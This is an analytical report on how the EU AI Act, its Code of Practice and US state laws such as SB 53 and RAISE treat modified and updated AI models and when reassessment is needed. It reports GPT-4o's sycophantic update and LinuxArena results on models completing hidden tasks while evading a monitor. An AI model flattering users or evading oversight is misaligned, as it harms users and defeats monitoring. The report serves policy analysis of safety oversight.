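A modifier below the one-third threshold has little reason to check whether it has made a significant change. The guidelines contain no separate duty to run tests, and without testing the company has no evidence that it is a provider. If it runs tests and finds a significant change, it takes on a provider's duties, which a less careful company could avoid by not testing.

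The original provider may not know that its model has been modified. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Commission does not specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, but notes that the Act does not require modifiers to send the provider any information. It advises providers to obtain reports of modifications and audit rights by contract. That is difficult for open-source models, because some restrictions on modifying or distributing a model would disqualify its provider from the Act's open-source exemptions.

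Orrick also suggests an exception, based on the Blue Guide, that could make a company the provider after even light fine-tuning if it sells the modified model under its own name. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 62, under which a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant.

The AI Office can evaluate models itself, and companies that build systems on a model can complain to the Office about the model's provider. Both routes depend on somebody noticing the change, because a company that considers its modification below the threshold does not notify anyone.

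Lawmakers could give modifiers lighter duties that don't depend on provider status. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers requiring them to test modified models for new dangerous capabilities or to report risks and incidents. It also considers requiring the original developers to add safeguards and limit certain modifications. Requiring modifiers to test would remove their incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities, but it would also burden many small companies whose changes are harmless.

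### Fine-tuning services, chains, distillation and merging

The guidelines assume that one company trains a model and another company later modifies it. Several common practices fit this picture badly.

**Fine-tuning through an online service.** A customer can upload examples to a developer's application programming interface (API), and the developer then trains a private copy of its model on them. The customer chooses the data, but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. In a footnote, the Commission says that who made the modification should be assessed case by case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. That factor suggests that the developer made the modification, in which case the fine-tuned version would probably count as part of the developer's own model and the one-third test would not apply. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's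 service, so on this reading OpenAI would be responsible for a version whose purpose and data came from outside researchers.

**Successive modifications.** Suppose four companies modify the 70-billion-parameter model one after another, each starting from the previous version and adding 10^24 FLOP. Each addition is less than a sixth of the original compute, but together they add about 63% and bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The guidelines do not specify whether "the original model" means the first one or the version each company received, but no company reaches one third under either reading. Orrick finds the same uncertainty when a single company makes several modifications over time, and advises companies to keep a running total.

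In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The annex excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. For example, if a developer trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the one-third threshold would be 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Another company that trains this model on 500 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers would use 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, even if the smaller model picks up much of the stronger one's skill.

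Developers can also merge two compatible models by combining their weights, for example by averaging them, which takes almost no compute. The annex is stricter here and adds the compute used to train the combined weights to the new model's cumulative total. Merging two models of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP each could therefore produce, within minutes, a model with 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP that is presumed to pose systemic risk. But most merges combine variants of the same base model, and the annex does not specify whether to count their shared training once or twice. It also does not specify whether the earlier training of the combined weights counts as part of the modification under the one-third test.

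Compute thresholds generally don't handle the reuse of models well. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components from existing models and spending more compute when the model answers. The one-third test doesn't count compute spent when the model answers.

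### The April 2025 draft and the guidelines in 2026

The European Commission first proposed fixed thresholds. In the April 2025 draft, a modifier would have been presumed a provider after using about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 that the Commission then proposed as the line for general-purpose models. For models with systemic risk, the figure was about 3 × 10^24. In the worked example, a modifier would have become a provider after fine-tuning on about 8 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion under the final rule. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts, describes the threshold as the same in both, which is wrong for all but a few models. (California's vetoed SB 1047 also used a fixed figure for fine-tuning.)

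The draft contained a second test for systemic risk, based on the sum of the original and modification compute. If the original model used less than 10^25 FLOP and the modification took the total above that, the modifier would have been presumed the provider of a model with systemic risk, provided it knew or should have known the original model's compute. The Commission reasoned that nobody would have assessed such a model for systemic risk before.

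That test does not appear in the final section on modifiers, which leaves a gap. If a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original. The indicator doesn't make the modifier a provider, and the original provider had no reason to assess systemic risk. This can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The draft test would also have covered the fourth company in the chain described above, if that company could have found out the total.

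The European Commission has said it may amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology and experience develop. In spring 2026, the official page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still carried the date 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another. These dates are weak evidence of a revision, because the publication describes the same 10^23 criterion and mentions no change to the one-third test.

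### Composer 2, a model that appears to cross the line

In July 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications met its criterion. Eight months later, the software company Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model that appears to exceed it by a wide margin. Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company continued Kimi's general training on a large dataset made up mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

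Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* recounts that a developer found the name by intercepting traffic from Cursor's software. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, then said that roughly a quarter of the total compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. By that figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original model, or about nine times the one-third threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the figure as about a quarter of the "pretraining", but the modification would exceed one third on that reading too.

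Cursor has not published the underlying numbers, and Robinson may not have counted compute in the way the annex requires. Cursor may have used much of its share to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, and the narrower count might exclude that compute. But Composer 2 would fall below the one-third threshold only if Cursor's counted compute were less than a ninth of what Robinson's statement implies.

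A better argument for Cursor might be that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said that it "won't help you do your taxes" and can't write poems. Under the guidelines, a model that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, whatever its compute. The April draft gave a code-only model as a possible example, but the final guidelines drop it and treat code as a form of text. Composer 2 also started as a general model, and it can search the web, write plans and answer questions, so the exemption is far from certain.

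If Composer 2 is a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor is probably its provider. Whether the model also has systemic risk depends on Kimi's training compute. With a quarter of the total compute from Kimi, Composer 2 would exceed 10^25 FLOP if the base took more than 2.5 × 10^24. The formula counts only the parameters used for each token, which for Kimi K2.5 is 32 billion out of 1.04 trillion, so the base would have reached that level after about 13 trillion tokens. That is realistic, since several much smaller models in the Commission's annex were trained on more data. If Composer 2 did exceed 10^25 FLOP, Cursor would have to assess the risks of the whole model, including the parts that Moonshot trained.

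Its successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor attributes 85% of the total compute to its own additional training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. By that figure, the additional training used more than five times the original model's compute, or about 17 times the one-third threshold.

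## When a developer's own updates and successor models require a new assessment

Cursor probably became the provider of a new model when it trained Kimi K2.5 much further, but if Moonshot had run the same training on its own model, the Commission would have treated the result as the same model. This difference follows from paragraphs 22 to 24 of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which cover a model's lifecycle.

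### One model from pre-training onwards

The European Commission considers that a general-purpose model's lifecycle begins when its large pre-training run starts. This run uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. It treats anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, both before and after release. The Commission reads "model" broadly because developers build models in overlapping steps, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. These steps include distilling, merging and quantising models (storing the weights at lower precision so that the model takes less computing power to run).

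The one-third test therefore has no equivalent for the original provider. Moonshot could use several times Kimi's original training compute for updates and still have one model. A second run as large as the first might count as a new pre-training run, but the guidelines set no size threshold.

The provider's later training still adds to the model's cumulative compute. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer would pass the 10^25 threshold after adding a little over 3.7 × 10^24. That update would move the existing model into the systemic-risk class without creating a new model. The Commission expects providers to track cumulative compute throughout a model's life and to notify it if the total passes the threshold. A provider that has persuaded the Commission to exempt its model from that class must also notify the Commission again after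 a "substantial change" in the facts behind the exemption.

For models with systemic risk, the duty to assess is continuous. The Commission expects ongoing measures, with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions in the model's life, but it does not define a key decision. The clearest occasion for a full assessment is when a provider places a model on the market. The Act defines that as the first time the provider makes the model available in the EU, so updating a model already on the market does not count as placing it there again.

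### What the Code requires before an update

The Code fills this gap for its signatories. Measure 7.6, as published on the Future of Life Institute's site, requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's risks. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish a full assessment and the updated report before making the change available. For other causes, it has "a reasonable amount of time".

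One of the listed grounds is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances. The Code's examples of causes are further post-training (the training that turns a pre-trained model into a usable product), access to additional tools, and more inference compute. Material changes in how people use the model, or in the products that contain it, also count. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the updated report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay.

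The listed grounds do not mention safeguards, although a developer can change a model's risk considerably by loosening them. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions with identical weights. Claude Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and is limited to vetted users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, but continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

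The list contains only examples, so a change like this could still require a full assessment if the developer's case for accepting the risk relied on the blocks. If nearly all the requests that Anthropic stopped blocking were harmless, its case would be as strong as before. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic holds the data on what it blocked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

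A developer has to judge whether a change is material before releasing it, when it knows least about the effects. OpenAI misjudged an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

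According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's standard checks included tests of maths, coding and chat, safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users, hands-on testing by experts, and a trial with a small number of users. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the experts thought the model felt slightly off, but the trial users seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

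The Code did not exist yet, but the case is a useful test of it. Further post-training, which the Code names as a cause, changed one of the model's propensities. Yet OpenAI expected "a fairly subtle update", so before release it would probably have concluded that the change was not material. A sycophancy test could have corrected that view. The rule is partly circular, because a developer needs some test results to know whether it must run the full set of tests. The Code's lighter evaluations at trigger points can provide those results, but the developer chooses what those evaluations measure.

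Even with hindsight, the Code might not have required a full assessment. Signatories only have to justify systemic risks, and the four they must always consider are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategic and aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, which doesn't fit a chatbot that flatters whoever is using it. Public mental health fits better, and the Code lists it among the risks signatories should draw on to find further systemic risks, but the developer would have had to identify it as one.

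The rule could also be too strict for urgent fixes. OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt was a deliberate change in the model's behaviour, and nobody can finish a full assessment overnight. The Code contains no exception for such fixes, but it probably doesn't need one. A fix that lowers the risk does not undermine the case for accepting that risk, and a rollback restores a version the developer has already tested.

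OpenAI drew a stricter conclusion than the Code's wording requires. It wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to add sycophancy tests and let behaviour problems block a release.

### The six-month update

The Code also has a rule that applies whether or not a change is material. If a model is among a signatory's most capable models on the market, the signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, based on a full assessment. There are three exceptions:

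- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an already accepted model for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

The first exception does not include the word "materially", so a developer that made five slight changes to a model's personality in six months would still have to report, even if it had rightly treated each one as immaterial.

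But the rule applies only to a signatory's most capable models, and developers now replace those quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 on 9 November. On that schedule, a model may no longer be among the company's most capable when its six months are up. The Code does not specify how far behind a model must fall to stop counting as one of the most capable, and the older model can stay on sale and have many users.

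### Safe reference models

The third exception depends on Appendix 2 of the Code, which lets a developer argue that a model is acceptable because it is no riskier than one already accepted. For each systemic risk, the developer compares the model with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions. First, the reference model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. Second, the developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable.

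A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 automatically meets the first condition, so it can be a safe reference even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own to count as similarly safe or safer. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reason to think it has risen. The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement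 error and missing information.

If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to get outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release, give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. The developer must still explain in the report why both models meet their conditions.

The reference model does not have to be the direct predecessor, and the choice of reference can change the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, rates its alignment risk (the risk that the model itself pursues harmful aims) as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Sonnet 5 would therefore have trouble qualifying against Sonnet 4.6, but it might qualify against one of Anthropic's stronger models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued similarly that Opus 5 was no more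 capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk was very low, and had no new concerning properties.

A developer can reasonably compare a model with a stronger one whose risk it has already accepted, but the two models' safeguards must also match. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave Fable 5 broader biology safeguards than Opus 5. A lower benchmark score than Fable 5's would therefore not be enough to show that Opus 5 is similarly safe for biological risk.

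If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped for the newer model. That is a long time if the reference lost its status because someone found it dangerous, since a similar model is probably dangerous too. In that case, the general duty to update the Model Report would usually require the developer to act sooner.

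A milder version of this happened to the argument for Opus 5. Within weeks of the model's release, Anthropic changed the alignment risk rating on which the Opus 5 comparison relied. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its August assessment of its models as a group, raised the rating from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Fable 5 would presumably have kept its status, as Anthropic still considered the risk acceptable.

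### A chain of five updates

Suppose a safe reference model solves 40 of 100 tasks on a cyberattack benchmark, and its developer treats an increase of up to 2 points as minor (the Code gives no figure). The developer then releases five updates, which score 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50. Each update is within 2 points of the version before it, but only the first is within 2 points of the reference model.

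Whether this is allowed depends on which version is the reference, which the Code only partly specifies. Its glossary states that "model" means a single version when signatories compare models, so the developer must name one. That version must also have completed the full assessment. The first update presumably did not, because Appendix 2 refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment for models with this status. On this reading, the first update cannot be the reference for the second, and the developer must compare all five updates with the original score of 40.

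The text does not rule out the developer's possible reply that the exemptions are part of the Code's process, so a model that properly used them has completed it. The first reading is better because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and a moving baseline would defeat that aim.

A fixed baseline also makes gradual change easier to detect. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.1. A 2-point rise between consecutive versions could easily be chance, but the total rise of 10 points from the baseline is nearly five times the standard error.

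For updates that don't rely on Appendix 2, the baseline is the current Model Report's justification for accepting the risk. If the developer has not revised that report, all five updates count together. If it revises the report after every update, the comparison restarts each time, but the developer must still comply with the risk limits in its own framework. If that framework requires stronger safeguards once a model solves half the tasks, the fifth update would reach the limit, however small each update is. Such a limit protects against slow drift better than any comparison between versions, provided that the quick benchmark measures the ability that the limit is based on.

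The benchmarks change too. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* warns that its safety results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards because the company had improved its tests, so outsiders can't use published figures to add up the changes from one model to the next. A developer can avoid this problem by running the new test on its old models, as Anthropic did after revising a multiple-choice virology test. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, which suggests that a margin of 2 or 3 points on such a test is mostly noise.

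Anthropic's releases in 2026 also form a series of small steps. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, it found modest gains in Mythos 5.1. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 found that it "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic compared each model with the threshold as well as with earlier models. But because Mythos 5 was already a close call, even modest gains could bring a later model to the threshold.

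### When a release counts as a new model

Under the Commission's definition, a release is a new model if it comes from a new large pre-training run, whatever its name or version number. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 configurations of "a new large language model" and introduced version 5.2 as an upgrade, but neither description determines whether the release is legally a new model. Version 5.1's knowledge cutoff of June 2026 could reflect either a new pre-training run or further training on recent text. Distilled models are also hard to classify, because they have their own weights but the Commission names distillation as a way of developing the same model.

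A signatory must fully assess every new model before release, but must fully assess an update only if the change is material or the six-month rule applies. A major release usually requires a full assessment whether it is a new model or an update, since few developers could argue that a heavily advertised improvement is immaterial.

The classification matters more when a developer improves a product without an obvious new model. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a newsletter post by Mowshowitz, describes a dispute over an upgrade to Google's Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends more compute on each answer. Google did not think the upgrade's greater capability required a new assessment under its own framework, although it had run additional safety tests and said it would share them. Mowshowitz found this unacceptable. Critics at first believed the upgrade was the existing Gemini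 3 with better software around it, but later learned that it used the newer Gemini 3.1.

Under the Code, that distinction would matter less, because more inference compute can be a material change even if the weights stay the same. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in the same dispute that anyone willing to build such software and pay for more compute could already go well beyond Deep Think's abilities. If so, the upgrade added little risk, but the first assessment should have covered those abilities. Brown proposed that developers account for inference compute whenever they measure a model's abilities.

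### What Anthropic reran for Mythos 5.1

The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is unusually clear about which work was new. It appeared weeks after the August risk report, which described Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Anthropic presents much of the card as an update to that report.

| Part of the assessment | What Anthropic did for version 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Reran automated tests and expert red-teaming |
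| Cyberattacks | Reran tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off; reported none for Fable 5.1 |
| Outside testing of AI research skills | Commissioned a new assessment from METR, with 10 business days of access |
| Automated AI research tasks | Did not run them |
| Argument that alignment risk is low | Kept the core argument from August and updated some of its claims |

Anthropic skipped the automated research tasks because recent models had passed the best human scores on many of them, so it would have learned little from another high score. It relied on staff experience with the model, an internal test based on engineering problems its staff had solved, and overall measures of its research pace. It reported no cyber results for Fable 5.1 because its filters pass flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the two models perform almost identically on those tests. Leaving them out is sensible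 as long as the filters work. The Code also requires signatories to consider versions with few or no safeguards, which the Mythos tests cover.

Some of the repeated tests did not use the version that Anthropic released. According to the card's summary, all the evaluations in this part used the final version of Mythos 5.1, but according to the detailed account, the red-teaming and several automated scores came from an earlier version without safety training, because refusals would have lowered the results. Anthropic suspects that the earlier version was also somewhat worse at open-ended science. Weaknesses in that area were a main reason it concluded that the model remained below the threshold for novel weapons, and it acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence.

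The alignment argument has eight main claims, and Anthropic left the last four unchanged, including the claims that its threat modelling is sufficient and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. These claims depend on the company's procedures as well as the model, so reusing them after a few weeks is reasonable.

The first claim, that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, required more analysis. In LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitoring system detecting it, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview, a model from April. Anthropic had strengthened its monitor since April, so it also compared the models using the monitor from each one's own period. In that comparison, Mythos Preview succeeded in 15% of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it.

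Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at evading its oversight. That is a generous reading of the 22% figure, which is nearly one and a half times the old one. But Anthropic chose a sound baseline, because comparing the new model with one from several releases back can reveal changes that a comparison with the latest predecessor would miss.

### Older models still on sale

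A successor model's results can change what a developer should believe about older models. If the successor comes from further post-training of the same base, its new skills suggest what similar training could bring out in the older version. This matters most if outsiders can fine-tune that version. The evidence is weaker if the successor had its own pre-training run.

Developers can also apply new test methods to older models. For the LinuxArena comparison, Anthropic searched for the prompts that brought out Mythos Preview's best performance, as it had for Mythos 5.1, and got a new result for a model it had assessed months earlier. Assessing a successor can also lead evaluators to question earlier estimates. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as working without AI. While assessing Mythos 5.1, METR wrote that it suspected these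 estimates had been too high.

The Code does not require a signatory to reassess an older model just because it has released a successor. The release may even reduce scrutiny of the older model, because the six-month rule stops applying to a model that is no longer among the signatory's most capable.

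## "Substantially modified" and "material" in California, New York and other US laws

US state laws on advanced models leave more to the developer than the EU's Code does. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require a developer to publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but neither defines the phrase. Large developers must publish an explanation of how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified.

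### The thresholds in SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a general model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading control.

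A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information is enough.

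A large developer's framework must describe how the developer determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but the law doesn't define the term for them or require them to publish criteria. They can't be fined for failing to report, because the law's penalty clause covers only large developers.

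The trigger in SB 53 directly requires only a report, in which a large developer summarises the assessments it carried out under its own framework. SB 53 adds no tests of its own, so the developer must run new tests for an update only if its framework requires them. If it doesn't run those tests, it risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

This, too, is triggered only by a change to the model. In the break-in example, the university's June result would not require a new report, because the developer has not released a modified version.

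**Changes to the framework.** Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This rule covers changes to the document, not to the model. A developer would presumably have to publish an increase in the test score at which it requires stronger safeguards, but not a correction to a job title. SB 53 doesn't define "material" here either, but it does require the developer to review the whole framework at least once a year.

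The 10^26 compute figure includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The word "other" suggests that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning always count, and that a developer has to judge materiality only for other modifications, such as merging models.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' laws, notes that post-training can therefore push a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and later adds 1.2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, so only the updated version is a frontier model. Because the developer is releasing a new frontier model, it would probably have to publish a report even if the update changed too little to count as a substantial modification.

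The compute count is harder to apply to companies that modify someone else's model. Because it includes the original training run, a lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is arguably a frontier model too. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which suggests that only the company's own compute matters. On that reading, a law firm that fine-tunes a frontier model on contracts has no duties under SB 53. Cooley nevertheless advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the laws cover them.

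Cursor's Composer 2 appears to far exceed the EU's one-third threshold, but it would probably fall outside SB 53 on either reading. If a quarter of its compute came from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot would have had to train Kimi on about 130 trillion tokens for the total to reach 10^26 operations. The largest token count cited earlier from the Commission's annex is 36 trillion.

### How New York's wording differs

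Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version, based on California's law, on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The three thresholds are the same, including the 30 days and the 10^26 operations, and New York, like California, doesn't define "substantially modified".

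But the two states differ in how much a developer must explain. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of topics, including how it determines that a model is substantially modified. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the rewritten act, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A developer that wrote only that it decides case by case might satisfy California's wording, but it would struggle to call that a detailed description in New York.

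California's law also requires a liberal interpretation in line with its purposes, which would help the state's attorney general argue for a broad reading of "substantially modified". New York's law has no such requirement, but its maximum penalty is higher, at $3 million for each violation after the first.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every two years, or earlier if there is a "material change" in the information. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a change to a model would not trigger an early renewal.

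The rewriting removed several rules that bore more directly on reassessment. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for any changes in their models' capabilities. Their testing procedures would have had to address whether someone could increase the risk by modifying a model, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. The original would also have prohibited deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because "deploy" included using a model, new evidence about an unchanged model could arguably have made continued use unlawful.

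However, the original bill did not require a report for each substantially modified model. It did cover some models made by distillation, which the new version covers only if they exceed 10^26 operations themselves. Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new version resolved that objection but introduced an undefined threshold.

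Illinois has since adopted the same wording. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law requires the same report for a "substantially modified" model and sets the same 30-day period for a material modification to the framework. Illinois also requires independent audits of developers. An auditor could, in principle, check whether a developer applied its published criteria to updates it released without a report, which outsiders in the other two states can't easily do.

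### Which agencies could supply a definition

California gave no agency general power to define the terms in SB 53. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers replaced this power with an annual report to the legislature.

The California Department of Technology writes that report, which covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its call for input, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, requested comments on those three terms by 1 June 2026. The department could recommend a clearer version of "other material modifications", since that phrase is part of the definition of a frontier model, but "substantially modified" is outside the review. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's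 online register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists that deadline but no filed report.

New York's regulator has much more freedom. The RAISE Act created an office, now called DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could define "substantially modified" itself. From 2028 it will also publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to any part of the act.

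DIGIT is very new. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported on 21 September that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, would join as deputy director. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the office opened registration for large developers on 10 November. Neither report mentions a proposed definition.

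### What a published criterion has to settle

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, large developers have had to publish their method for deciding when a model has been substantially modified. The law sets no minimum for how specific the method must be, and different criteria can appear to satisfy the wording but give different results for the same update.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes a transparency report. Three months later, the developer fine-tunes the model with another 4 × 10^23 operations, which raises the model's score on a cyberattack benchmark from 40 to 46 out of 100. The developer also connects the model to a command line but keeps the product's name the same.

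If the developer's framework defined a substantial modification as one that adds at least 10% to training compute, this update would not qualify, because it adds only 0.2%. If the framework used a gain of five points on any test of dangerous capabilities, the update would require a report. If the framework let the safety team judge whether the model's risk profile had changed significantly, nobody outside the company could predict the team's decision or show afterwards that it was wrong.

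A useful criterion would also specify the baseline version. Otherwise the developer could compare each update with the one before, and a series of small gains would never require a report. Neither state's law specifies the baseline.

New models and numbered upgrades are usually easy to classify. The definition matters more for changes that involve no training. If a developer loosened the safeguards on a model above 10^26 operations, the way Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology blocks, the developer could argue that it had modified the safeguards and not the model. It could argue something similar if it only allowed the model to use more compute on each answer, as Google's Deep Think does. A framework that defined substantial modification only by training would not cover either change.

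### Laws that define the change themselves

Another California AI law, AB 2013, defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that materially changes a generative AI system's functionality or performance, expressly including the results of retraining and fine-tuning. The law, which also took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish information about their training data before they release a system to the public and again before each substantial modification.

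This definition is based on the effect of a change, so it could cover a little fine-tuning that makes a model much better at finding software flaws. Connecting a model to a command line would probably count too, since that changes what the system can do. But the definition uses "materially" to explain "substantial" and gives no measure for either. It also covers changes unrelated to safety, such as much better translation. That suits a law about training data, but it would be a poor guide to when to repeat a test of whether a model can help with weapons.

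SB 53's official summary mentions the duty in AB 2013, but SB 53 does not adopt AB 2013's definition of "substantially modified". A court might still look to AB 2013 for the phrase's ordinary meaning. A developer could reply that lawmakers had that definition available and chose to let large developers explain their own definitions.

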